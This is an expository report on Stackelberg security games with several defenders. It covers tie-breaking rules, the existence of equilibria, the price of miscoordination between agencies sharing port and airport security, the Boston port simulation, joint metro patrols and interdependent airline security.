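# Security games with several defenders: miscoordination between law enforcement agencies and the existence of equilibrium

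## Security games with one defender, and what changes when there are several

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few patrols to protect every target at once, and an attacker, who studies the patrols before choosing a target. It is a type of Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a plan and another (the follower) sees the plan and makes the best reply to it. The defender is the leader because a patrol plan stays in place long enough for a patient observer of an airport or harbour to learn it. If the defender draws each day's assignment at random, the observer still cannot know where a patrol will be tomorrow. Solving the game means finding the best probabilities for that draw.

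The practical motive for this work was that attackers can exploit predictable patrols (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*). *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two early programs. ARMOR helped police at Los Angeles International Airport place checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and assign bomb-sniffing dogs. IRIS did similar work for the US Federal Air Marshals, who ride armed on commercial flights. A system for US Coast Guard port patrols followed. All this work treated the defender as a single agency that controlled every patrol. Large ports and airports don't work that way, so researchers developed models with several defenders. Many of the problems in those models already occur on a small scale with one defender.

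### Targets, coverage and payoffs

A target is anything the attacker may strike, such as a terminal, a ferry or a flight. A resource is one unit of protection, such as a canine team, a boat or an air marshal. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource protects together. For example, an air marshal who flies out and back protects both flights or neither. A pure strategy for the defender assigns each resource to a schedule it can carry out, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over these assignments.

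The coverage of a target is the probability that at least one resource protects it, so adding a second resource to a target that is already protected does not increase its coverage. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets. One assignment protects the first and second targets, another protects the second and third, and the defender uses each half the time. Coverage is then 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

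Each target carries four payoffs. The defender receives Dᶜ if the attacker strikes the target while it is covered and Dᵘ if it is uncovered; the attacker receives Aᶜ or Aᵘ. If the attacker strikes a target with coverage c, then:

- the defender's expected utility is c·Dᶜ + (1 − c)·Dᵘ
- the attacker's expected utility is c·Aᶜ + (1 − c)·Aᵘ

The model assumes that Dᶜ is greater than Dᵘ and that Aᵘ is greater than Aᶜ, so protection always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It does not assume that one side's loss equals the other's gain. An attacker may care about the attack's cost or propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

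Suppose that the defender has one patrol and two targets. The first is worth 3 to the attacker and the second is worth 1 if unprotected, and each is worth 0 if protected. Let c be the coverage of the first target, which leaves 1 − c for the second. The attacker expects 3(1 − c) from the first target and c from the second. If the patrol always stays at the first target, the attacker goes to the second and gets 1. If the patrol divides its time equally, the attacker goes to the first and gets 1.5. The attacker's best option is worth least when the two values meet:

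3(1 − c) = c, so c = 3/4.

The first target gets coverage 3/4, the second gets 1/4, and the attacker expects 3/4 wherever it goes.

### Ties, and who benefits from them

Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) explain in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* why this plan leaves the attacker indifferent. If the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could gain by moving a little coverage there from the others, because the attacker would still strike the same target, now better protected. The defender can keep doing this until another target becomes equally attractive. There are exceptions, such as when no coverage is left to move, but using patrols well normally leads to ties.

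Several targets may be equally attractive to the attacker, so a theory of optimal patrols has to specify which one the attacker strikes. The attacker is indifferent, but the choice may matter a great deal to the defender. Under the optimistic tie-breaking rule, the attacker picks the tied target that is best for the defender. A plan that is optimal under this rule, together with the attacker's reply, forms a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic rule, the attacker picks the tied target that is worst for the defender, and the solution is a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Some later papers use a uniform rule, under which the attacker chooses among the tied targets at random.

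Under the pessimistic rule, which seems prudent for a police force, an optimal plan may not exist. Suppose one patrol protects two targets, A and B, which are identical to the attacker. The defender loses 10 from an attack on A, or 8 if A is covered, and loses 2 from an attack on B, or 1 if B is covered. The defender much prefers an attack on B. The attacker goes wherever coverage is lower, so the defender can draw the attack to B by covering it slightly less than A. If B's coverage b is below 1/2, the defender's utility is −(2 − b), which rises as b approaches 1/2. At b = 1/2 the targets tie, and the pessimistic rule assumes the attacker chooses A, so no value of b is best.

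| Coverage of B | Target the attacker strikes | Utility, pessimistic rule | Utility, optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | B | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| 0.49 | B | −1.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.499 | B | −1.501 | −1.501 |
| 0.50 | tie between A and B | −9 | −1.50 |
| 0.51 | A | −9.02 | −9.02 |

Under the pessimistic rule, the defender's utility rises towards −1.5 as the plan approaches 1/2 from below, then drops to −9 at the tie at 1/2. Any plan below 1/2 can be improved by moving slightly closer to 1/2, so no plan is best and there is no weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the optimistic rule, the defender chooses 1/2 and gets −1.5.

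With one defender, a strong equilibrium always exists, but a weak one may not. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) extends both results to risk-averse players. Its notation gives the optimistic value as a maximum over the leader's plans and the pessimistic value as a supremum, which the leader can approach but may not reach.

Most of the security literature adopted the optimistic rule, and the table shows the usual justification for it. The defender can set B's coverage at 0.499, which makes B the attacker's only best choice and loses the defender only a thousandth of a unit. The strong equilibrium is then shorthand for a plan very near it that works however the attacker breaks ties.

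In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) found that this defence can fail when patrols follow schedules. One of their examples has four targets and one resource, which protects either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
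| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 2, where a successful defence is worth 100. In the strong equilibrium, the defender runs each schedule half the time. Targets 1, 2 and 3 are then worth exactly 0 to the attacker, who breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking target 2, and the defender expects 50. But target 2 is never the attacker's only best choice, so no small change in the patrols leads a hostile attacker to strike it. If the defender patrols the first three targets a little less, target 3 becomes the most attractive of them. If it patrols them a little more, all three become bad for the attacker, and target 1 is the least bad. The defender therefore gets about 0 when its patrols are close to those of the strong equilibrium.

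Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some plan makes it the attacker's unique best choice, and they look for the plan with the highest utility that the defender can guarantee by making small adjustments. In the example, that plan runs the three-target schedule with probability 9/14 and draws the attacker to target 4, which gives the defender a utility of about 8.8. The strong equilibrium also overstated what the defender could guarantee in random games. Across ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or five resources, this happened in 18% to 38% of the games, and in 4% to 14% another plan had a better guarantee.

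The difficulty largely disappears if we assume the subset rule, which lets a defender leave out any part of a schedule. The defender can then lower coverage at one target without changing it at the others. Guo and colleagues prove that, under this rule, small adjustments can induce any strong equilibrium in which the attacked target has some coverage. The rule is realistic for a foot patrol, which can skip a stop, but less so for an air marshal on a series of connecting flights, who can hardly skip the middle one.

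In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs in a Stackelberg game form an interval. In generic games, which have no special coincidences among the payoffs, this interval is a single value, so how ties are broken doesn't change the leader's equilibrium payoff. Schedules create other coincidences because they force several targets to have the same coverage.

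### Nash equilibrium, and why jumps in payoff matter

So far, only the defender has had a plan to optimise, and the attacker has responded to it. With several defenders, each one's best plan depends on the others' plans, and the natural solution concept is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In an ε-equilibrium, a player may gain by deviating alone, but never more than ε, where ε can be any positive number, however small.

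Nash equilibrium usually describes players who move at the same time, but a player can sometimes get a higher payoff by moving first. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the leader chooses between a and b and the follower between c and d. The payoffs, the leader's first, are (1, 1) for a and c, (3, 0) for a and d, (0, 0) for b and c, and (2, 1) for b and d. If both move at once, the leader plays a, which is better than b whatever the follower does, so the follower plays c and the leader gets 1. If the leader can instead commit to playing a and b half the time each, the follower is indifferent between c and d. With the tie broken in the leader's favour, the follower plays d and the leader gets 2.5 on average. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs with commitment are at least as high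 as in the simultaneous game.

In many security games, any plan that is optimal against an attacker who observes the patrols (a Stackelberg plan) is also a Nash equilibrium plan against one who does not. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this always holds under the subset rule. A single defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can then follow the Stackelberg plan.

As for existence, John Nash's theorem covers every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that the players may randomise. A security game with simultaneous moves is of this kind, so it always has a Nash equilibrium. But once the attacker observes the plan, the defender's choice is the plan itself, a point in a continuous range of probabilities, and the game needs a different theorem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* contains the standard one, which carries the names of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg.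 It guarantees an equilibrium without any further randomisation if:

- each player's set of strategies is a nonempty, compact and convex part of ordinary space (compact means closed and bounded; convex means that any mixture of two strategies is also a strategy)
- each player's payoff is continuous in everyone's strategies
- each player's payoff is quasiconcave in its own strategy, so that a mixture of two strategies is never worse than both of them

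The proof follows each player's best replies as the other players change their plans. Continuity and compactness ensure that a best reply exists. Quasiconcavity makes the best replies a connected set without holes, and continuity also keeps this set from breaking apart as the other plans change. A fixed-point theorem then gives a combination of plans in which each plan is a best reply to the others.

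The game with targets A and B fails only the continuity condition, but that is enough to leave the defender without a best plan. Its plans form an interval, the values of b from 0 to 1, and under the pessimistic rule the defender's utility rises and then falls, so it is quasiconcave. The payoff at each target changes smoothly with coverage, but the attacker watches the patrols and switches from B to A as soon as A becomes the softer target, so a tiny change in the plan can make the defender's utility jump.

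Such jumps are common in economics. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, lists a firm that loses its customers when its price rises above the lowest rival price, a bidder whose offer becomes just high enough to win, and a politician whose votes reach the winning threshold. Reny also describes a game by Maurice Sion in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 scores 1 by choosing 0 when player 2's number is at most 1/2, or by choosing 1 when player 2's number is above 1/2. Otherwise player 1 scores 0, and player 2 wants to keep the score down. Each player can get the result it wants if it knows the other's number, so no pair of definite choices is stable. An equilibrium does exist if the rules are changed so that player 1 scores 0 when it chooses 0 and player 2 chooses exactly 1/2, because player 2 can then choose 1/2 and prevent player 1 from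 scoring with any number. Whether the game has an equilibrium therefore depends on the payoff at a single point. Tie-breaking rules can have the same effect in a security game, which is why they matter so much later in this report.

A lone defender still has an optimal strategy despite jumps in its utility if its utility at a tie is at least as high as the values just beside the tie, which the optimistic rule guarantees. Reny discusses a version of this condition for several players, due to Simon (1987), which requires that whenever one player's payoff jumps down, some other player's payoff jumps up. Together with a further requirement, roughly that each player can protect its payoff against slight changes by the others, this ensures that an equilibrium exists in many economic games, where customers who leave one firm go to another. It helps little when defenders are pessimistic. At a tie,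 each defender expects the attacker to choose the target that is worst for that defender, so no defender's payoff can jump up there, and the condition fails as soon as any defender's payoff jumps down.

A more radical solution is to change what counts as a mixed strategy. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use finitely additive probabilities. These obey the usual addition rule for two mutually exclusive events, but not necessarily for infinitely many. In the game with A and B, such a probability could assign 1 to every interval of values of b just below 1/2, however short, and 0 to each individual value. The defender would then get exactly −1.5. This solves the existence problem mathematically, but a dispatcher cannot draw a patrol plan from it. An ε-equilibrium is simpler to use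 in practice, since setting b to 1/2 − ε gives the defender a payoff within ε of −1.5.

### Several agencies at one port

At the port of New York and at Los Angeles International Airport, city police, state agencies and federal agencies share responsibility for security, but each controls its own resources and schedules. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues start from this situation in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, and report that at major ports the Coast Guard and the various police departments each plan their own boat patrols, with no central scheduling. Gan and colleagues add international examples, such as countries' separate operations against oil theft in the waters between Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, and against illegal fishing between India and Sri Lanka.

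Putting all the patrols under one planner would make such a port a single-defender game again. Otherwise, three things can go wrong, and each requires a different model.

One change is that agencies may fail to coordinate the timing of their patrols. If two agencies each guard the same pier on half of all days and take turns, the pier has coverage 1. If each draws its days independently, both stay away on a quarter of the days and coverage is only 3/4. If agency i protects a target with probability xᵢ, independent patrols give coverage 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). When two patrols meet at one target, the second adds no protection. This happens even when the agencies have the same goals. Jiang and colleagues measure the loss by the price of miscoordination, the worst-case ratio of the best utility with synchronised patrols to the best utility with independently randomised ones.

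Agencies may also rank the targets differently. A city force might worry most about a commuter ferry and a federal agency about a fuel terminal. Optimistic tie-breaking then stops making sense, because the defenders may disagree about which target they would rather have attacked. If the ferry and the terminal tie, each agency would expect the attacker to choose the other's priority, and they cannot both be right. Gan and colleagues therefore adopt the pessimistic rule, although even a single defender may have no optimal plan under it.

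Finally, an agency may protect itself at a neighbour's expense. In the earlier example, the single defender weighed a loss of about 9 at target A against a loss of about 1.5 at target B and steered the attacker to B. If A and B belong to separate agencies that each care only about their own target, neither has a reason to make that comparison. Each wants slightly more coverage than the other, so that the attacker goes to its neighbour, and an agency can see its patrols as a success when they have only moved the attack to the other target.

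In each case the question is whether the agencies' plans can settle down. Gan and colleagues define a Nash–Stackelberg equilibrium as a set of patrol plans from which no single defender gains by deviating, given that the attacker sees the plans and responds optimally. Written out with a tolerance ε, the condition for each defender i is

Uᵢ(X) ≥ Uᵢ(X′) − ε,

where X is the current set of plans and X′ is any set that differs from it only in defender i's plan. The attacker's reply enters on both sides, because a defender who changes its patrols must reckon with an attacker who sees the change. With ε = 0 the equilibrium is exact.

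Under pessimistic tie-breaking, an exact equilibrium is not guaranteed in general, because a game with one defender is a special case and the game with A and B has no exact equilibrium. Approximate equilibrium is also harder to establish with several defenders. A single defender can stop just short of the tie and do nearly as well as possible, but when one of several agencies does the same, another may be able to gain a lot by changing its plan. Gan and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under mild assumptions, agencies with different priorities over shared targets have an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero. They also study the limit equilibrium that these plans approach as ε goes to zero.

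If all the agencies have the same payoffs, none gains by sending the attacker elsewhere, and they always agree on which tied target is best. Gan and colleagues observe that the small-adjustment argument for optimistic tie-breaking then carries over from the single-defender game. Timing is the only remaining source of loss.

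## Agencies with the same goal but separate patrol schedules: the 2013 results

Agencies that agree on how much each attack would harm them can still waste patrols by sending two boats to the same pier on the same day, or by planning without accounting for what the others will do. Jiang and colleagues measured both kinds of loss in 2013. In their model, each agency has its own resources, but all agencies get the same utility from an attack on any given target. The subset rule holds, so a patrol may skip any stop on its route.

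With synchronised patrols, a single random draw sets every agency's assignment for the day, so one agency's position can depend on another's. With independent patrols, the agencies may agree beforehand how often each will visit each target, but each makes its own daily draw. The price of miscoordination is the utility of the best synchronised plan divided by that of the best independent plan. This ratio makes sense only if utilities are never negative, so Jiang and colleagues first add a constant to the defenders' payoffs that makes the worst possible outcome worth 0. A ratio of 2 then means that the best independent plan improves on the worst outcome by half as much as the best synchronised plan does.

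### Two patrols and three targets

Suppose two agencies have one patrol each to protect three targets in a row. The first agency can protect the left or the middle target, and the second can protect the middle or the right one. The defenders get 1 if the attacker strikes a protected target and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's payoffs are the reverse. The attacker therefore strikes the target with the least coverage, so the defenders want to make the lowest coverage as high as possible.

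Synchronised patrols can always protect different targets. They cover the left and middle targets on a third of days, the left and right on another third, and the middle and right on the rest, so each target is covered 2/3 of the time.

If the agencies keep these habits but draw independently, each is at its outer target on 2/3 of days. Both are then away from the middle on 4/9 of days, and its coverage drops to 5/9. They can recover part of the loss by going to the middle more often. Let p be the probability that an agency stays at its outer target. The outer targets have coverage p and the middle has coverage 1 − p², and the lowest of the three is highest when they are equal:

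p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The ratio of 2/3 to 0.618 is about 1.08. The whole loss comes from the 15% of days when both patrols go to the middle.

The square root suggests why independent plans are hard to compute. Separate draws multiply the agencies' probabilities together, which makes the problem nonlinear. With one shared draw, coverage is a weighted average over joint assignments, and linear programming finds the best weights. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) study the general version, in which a team with one common payoff faces an opponent who wants the opposite. They note that finding the team's best independent plan is computationally hard even when the number of players is fixed.

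That plan is stable, because if one agency could gain by deviating from it, the common utility would rise and the plan would not have been the best. But the agencies may instead settle on a worse plan that is also stable. Suppose that two guards can each stand at either of two doors and stop an intruder only if both are at the intruder's door. If each guard picks a door by tossing a coin, they succeed a quarter of the time. If both always stand at the first door, the intruder takes the second and they never succeed, but neither guard can improve the result by moving alone. Basilico and colleagues show that in games of this kind the worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse for the team than the best one.

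### Why the loss has no limit in general

The loss was small when the three targets were equally important. Jiang and colleagues show that, with the same patrols and targets, different payoffs can make the loss arbitrarily large.

| Target | Defenders, uncovered | Defenders, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1 | x | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | z | 0 |

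Here x is greater than 1 and z is very large. An attack on the middle target is the worst outcome for the defenders even if a patrol is there, so they have to keep the attacker away from it. An outer target is never worth more than 1 to the attacker, so the middle must be unprotected with probability at most 1/z.

Synchronised agencies can take turns patrolling the middle target. The middle target then has coverage 1, each outer target has coverage 1/2, and the defenders get (1 + x)/2.

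Suppose instead that the agencies draw their schedules independently and are at their outer targets with probabilities p and q. The middle is unprotected with probability at least pq, so pq can be at most 1/z, and the smaller of p and q can be at most 1/√z. The attacker strikes the less protected outer target, and the defenders get at most 1 + (x − 1)/√z. If x is 99 and z is 10,000, they get at most 1.98, compared with 50 for agencies that take turns. As z grows, the ratio of the payoff from taking turns to the payoff from independent draws approaches (1 + x)/2. Since x can be any number above 1, the price of miscoordination has no upper bound.

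In effect, one agency has to guard the middle permanently and abandon its outer target. The agencies could avoid this without a joint command by drawing lots each day to decide which of them guards the middle.

### Identical targets

If all targets have the same payoffs, the attacker strikes the one with the least coverage, and the defenders' utility is proportional to that coverage. Jiang and colleagues prove that the price of miscoordination is then at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The proof turns the best synchronised plan into an independent one:

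1. Wherever two patrols protect the same target at once, remove one of them, as the subset rule allows. Coverage stays the same, and each target's coverage s is now simply the sum of the agencies' separate probabilities, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
2. Let every agency keep its probabilities but make its own draw. Coverage falls to 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ).
3. Because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the new coverage is at least 1 − e⁻ˢ. As a share of s, this is smallest when s = 1, where it is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

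Every target therefore keeps at least 63% of its coverage, and the best independent plan does at least as well as this one. The guarantee is better with fewer agencies. When agencies split a target's days equally, the target keeps 75% of its coverage with two agencies (as at the pier in the earlier example), 70% with three and 65% with ten.

Optimisation researchers call this kind of ratio the correlation gap. In *Mechanism Design via Correlation Gap* (2010), the gap likewise approaches e/(e − 1) as the number of items increases, in a setting where only one chosen item can count. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) explains that the constant applies to every nonnegative quantity that never falls as items are added and has diminishing returns. The paper also cites a result that suggests partial coordination could help. For a single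 target that needs only one patrol, the gap is at most 4/3 if each pair of agencies must act independently but the group as a whole may coordinate.

Jiang and colleagues extend the row of three targets into a chain to show that the loss can be substantial even when the targets are identical. The chain has d + 1 targets and d agencies with one patrol each, and patrol i can protect target i or target i + 1. Synchronised patrols can leave just one target unprotected each day, chosen at random, so every target has coverage 1 − 1/(d + 1), which is close to 1 in a long chain.

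Independent patrols cannot give every target coverage of 3/4, however long the chain. To reach that level, the first patrol would have to spend at least half its time at the first target, because no other patrol can reach it. That would leave at most half its time for the second target. The second patrol would then have to spend at least half its time at the second target, because otherwise the coverage there would be below 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The same reasoning applies to each patrol along the chain, so the last patrol would have at most half its time left for the last target. No other patrol can reach that target, so its coverage would be at most 1/2, which is below the required 3/4.

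The best independent plan for a chain makes all coverages equal, as in the three-target example. Solving the equations shows how slowly the loss builds up:

| Agencies | Coverage, synchronised | Coverage, independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.735 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.750 | 1.32 |

The ratio approaches 4/3, so the worst case for identical targets lies somewhere between 1.33 and 1.58.

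These figures are modest because one patrol is enough to protect a target. In the guards-and-doors game, by contrast, every guard has to be in the right place. With m doors and k guards, a synchronised team succeeds with probability 1/m and an independent one with probability 1/mᵏ, so the ratio is mᵏ⁻¹. Three guards at five doors are 25 times less likely to succeed without synchronisation. Basilico and colleagues prove that no game of this size, with payoffs between 0 and 1, has a larger ratio. They also find that such losses are unusual. In randomly generated games with two team members, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew.

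Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, found a case between these extremes. In their game, a team of travellers crosses a road network while opponents add costs to some of the roads. The team's loss from drawing routes independently grows at most in proportion to the number of travellers. Orzech and Rinard attribute the difference to the fact that these opponents can make a road more costly but cannot close it.

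### Planning as if the other agencies did not exist

Even the best independent plan requires the agencies to agree on how often each will visit each target. Jiang and colleagues think a more pessimistic model is closer to reality. In this model, the agencies plan one after another. The first chooses the plan that would be best if it were alone, and each later agency takes the earlier plans as fixed and ignores any agency still to come. The price of sequential commitment is the worst-case ratio of the best utility with synchronised patrols to the utility from this sequential planning. It is defined separately for the best and worst orders of agencies.

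Suppose a harbour has k identical targets on its north shore and k on its south shore. One agency's boat can protect the whole north shore or any single target in the south. The other agency's boat can protect the whole south shore or any single target in the north. If the first boat protects the north shore and the second protects the south shore, every target has coverage 1 without randomisation.

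But the agency that plans first does not count on the other boat. If it kept its boat in the north, its plan alone would leave the south unprotected, and the attacker would strike there. It therefore divides its time equally among its k + 1 possible schedules, which gives every target coverage 1/(k + 1). The second agency finds all the targets equally protected and does the same. Each target ends up with coverage of at most 2/(k + 1), so the ratio is at least (k + 1)/2. With nine targets on each shore, each target's coverage is below 0.2, although the two boats could have protected every target.

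The result holds even if the second agency can synchronise its boat with the first agency's. The price of miscoordination in this harbour is 1, because the simple division by shore is an independent plan. The entire loss therefore comes from each agency planning as if it were alone.

Jiang and colleagues also show that, with identical targets, the loss grows at most linearly with k, the largest number of targets that one agency can protect at once. They assume that every agency can reach every target, though not all at the same time. Otherwise, an agency that planned alone would see some target left uncovered whatever it did, and so would see no benefit in patrolling.

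If each of d agencies can protect at most k of the n targets at any moment, even synchronised patrols can guarantee every target coverage of at most dk/n or 1, whichever is smaller. An agency that plans alone can always visit the targets one at a time, so its plan gives each target coverage of at least 1/n. Together, d such plans give each target coverage of at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵈ, which is at least 1 − e^(−d/n). The coverage that synchronised patrols can guarantee every target is therefore at most k·e/(e − 1), or about 1.58k, times what the separate plans guarantee.

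A boat that can protect many targets in one patrol is most useful when someone else protects the rest. An agency that plans alone cannot rely on that, so it loses more as each patrol protects more targets. If the targets have different values, the loss has no upper bound, even when each patrol protects only one target.

### The Boston port simulation

All these examples are designed to make the loss large. To see what happens in a more realistic game, Jiang and colleagues simulated patrols on the actual map of the port of Boston. There were two agencies with one boat each. A boat left its home base, spent two units of time checking each target it visited, and had to return within a time limit, which ranged from 14 to 28 units. The results are averages over 100 random draws of the target values from each of two distributions:

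| Distribution | Targets | Defenders, uncovered | Defenders, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | All | 0–9 | 20–39 | 20–39 | 0–9 |
| Heterogeneous | Shared by both boats | 1–5 | 6–10 | 30–59 | 0 |
| Heterogeneous | All others | 10–15 | 30–59 | 1–5 | 0 |

The heterogeneous distribution resembles the example with the unlimited loss: the attacker is very interested in a few shared targets, and an attack there is bad for the defenders even if a boat is present. The average ratios varied with the time limit. At their peaks they were:

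| Distribution | Best independent plan | Agencies plan in turn, worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 1.038 | 1.749 |
| Heterogeneous | 1.434 | 3.347 |

When the targets had similar values, independent boats achieved at least 96% of the synchronised utility on average, but boats that planned in turn achieved as little as 57%. With the heterogeneous values, these minimums fell to 70% and 30%. The peaks may occur at different time limits, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Still, they suggest that two agencies with targets of similar value would gain far more from sharing their plans than from synchronising their boats.

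In this port, the results were generally better when one particular agency planned first, and always using that order avoided the most extreme losses.

The curves are shaped like an upside-down U. With a short time limit, the boats' possible routes hardly overlap, so there is little to coordinate. As the limit rises, the routes overlap more and the losses grow. Beyond a certain limit, synchronised boats can protect every target all the time and cannot improve further, but uncoordinated boats keep improving, so the losses shrink. In the harbour with two shores, by contrast, the loss keeps growing with k because each increase in k also adds targets, whereas a real port has a fixed number of them.

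Simulations with two boats are a weak test of how much agencies lose by planning separately. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two because of the extreme computational burden. In the chain of identical targets, two agencies lose 7% of their coverage by drawing their patrols independently and a hundred lose 24%, so a port with five or six forces might do worse than these simulations suggest. The target values are also invented, and the heterogeneous ones were chosen to imitate a worst case. The ratio of 3.347 therefore shows how bad the loss can be on a real map, but not how often real targets have such values. The simulation also didn't use any record of how Boston's agencies plan their patrols.

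### Teamwork during the patrol

In the 2013 model, every patrol goes exactly where the random draw sends it, and a second patrol at a target adds nothing. Work on joint patrols changed both assumptions but kept the common goal. *Efficiently Solving Joint Activity Based Security Games* (Shieh, Jain and colleagues, 2013) presents algorithms for scheduling activities that several defenders must carry out together at particular times. *Efficient Solutions for Joint Activity-based Security Games* (Delle Fave, Rosoff and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment with joint patrols on a transit system.

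A plan for joint patrols can fail when one unit is late. Shieh, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Unleashing Dec-MDPs in Security Games*, consider teams on a metro, where an officer may miss a train while questioning someone, or leave the patrol to deal with a bomb threat. Units underground often cannot contact each other, and they may avoid radios that would reveal their positions. All units learn of a bomb threat through an emergency channel, but not of ordinary delays.

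The model is a decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), the standard model for a team whose members act on local information under uncertainty. It gives each unit a policy, which is a rule for where to go next from every station at every time. A unit that misses a train therefore still knows what to do, even though its colleagues do not know that it is late. A single planner draws one set of policies for the whole team before the patrol begins, so the units' random choices are coordinated at the start and only later events can disrupt that coordination.

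One visit to a station has effectiveness ξ, and k simultaneous visits have effectiveness 1 − (1 − ξ)ᵏ. If ξ is 0.6, two simultaneous visits have effectiveness 0.84 and three have about 0.94. It is therefore sometimes worth scheduling two patrols to meet, although in the 2013 model the second patrol added nothing.

There are far too many sets of policies to list, so the program builds up a collection of them. It finds the best mixture of the sets it has, looks for a new set that would improve the mixture, and repeats. To find a new set quickly, it plans the units one at a time and ignores those still to come. This shortcut did much harm to the agencies in the harbour, but it does little here. In *An extended study on addressing defender teamwork while accounting for uncertainty*, Shieh, Jiang and colleagues (2016) tried revising each unit's policy until the team's result stopped improving.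 In a preliminary test this raised the defenders' utility only from 0.849 to 0.861, and later tests showed no significant gain. They explain that the program can combine many sets of policies, so no single set has to be very good. An agency in the sequential model cannot correct the first plan in this way.

The experiments used random payoffs and small metro-like networks, usually with eight stations and four units. Plans that accounted for the benefit of joint visits did better than plans that left it out, and the advantage grew with the number of units. Accounting for delays also helped a great deal, but the test exaggerated this benefit because a unit whose plan left out delays stopped patrolling as soon as it was delayed.

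Some randomness made the policies more robust. When delays were twice as likely as the planner had assumed (10% instead of 5%), policies that always chose the apparently best move lost more than 30% of their value, while policies that sometimes chose other good moves lost less than 10%. The randomized policies did worse, however, when the assumed probability was correct.

### What a shared goal leaves out

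All of these models treat the agencies as one team, so Lou and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games*, classify the 2013 agencies as fundamentally cooperative. Because the agencies share a goal, Jiang and colleagues can describe a single schedule for all the patrols as the simplest and most effective remedy, though they doubt that agencies as independent as the New York Police Department and the Coast Guard would accept one. Agencies with conflicting priorities would first have to settle whose priorities the schedule should serve.

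Assuming a shared goal where there is none can also be risky. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Two team members face an adversary who has only one sensible action, so the outcome depends on the team. Each member can yield or insist. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, both get 0.

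A planner who ignored the difference between the members would give each the average payoff. If only one insisted, each would then get 4.5, and the only stable plan would be for both to yield. But with the true payoffs, each member can raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by insisting while the other yields. If both insist, the team's total falls from 12 to 0.

Zhang proves that the loss from ignoring such differences can be arbitrarily large. That result assumes that both members abandon the plan simultaneously; if only one does, the total in this example falls to 9. A mediator who privately tells each member what to do can achieve an average total of 10.5. Half the time, the mediator tells both to yield. The rest of the time, the mediator tells one to insist and the other to yield, choosing each member equally often to insist. Neither member then has a reason to disobey. No stable arrangement in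 this game achieves the full 12.

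## Agencies that each guard their own targets: when no equilibrium exists (2014 to 2017)

An airport's police force is responsible for the airport, and an electricity company is responsible for its own lines. Neither bears much of the financial loss or blame when an attacker strikes somewhere else. But one agency's protection can help its neighbours, because a bomb or computer virus that gets past one agency may travel on to the next. It can also harm them by diverting the attacker to their targets. Economists studied the helpful effect first.

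### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider two airlines that must decide whether to screen the bags their own passengers check in. If an airline does not screen, a bomb in one of its bags destroys one of its own planes with probability p. With probability q, a bomb moves on to the other airline, which has no time to screen transferred bags, and destroys a plane there. A lost plane costs L. In their numerical example, L is 1,000, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and screening costs 185. An airline's expected costs are then:

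| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 185 | 285 |
| Do not screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, and each airline pays 95 more in the one without screening. Both equilibria exist whenever the cost of screening lies between pL(1 − q) and pL, here between 180 and 200. Screening is worth less when the other airline does not screen, because an airline that screens may still lose a plane. In a computer network, where one infected machine can reach all the others, the incentive to pay for protection shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

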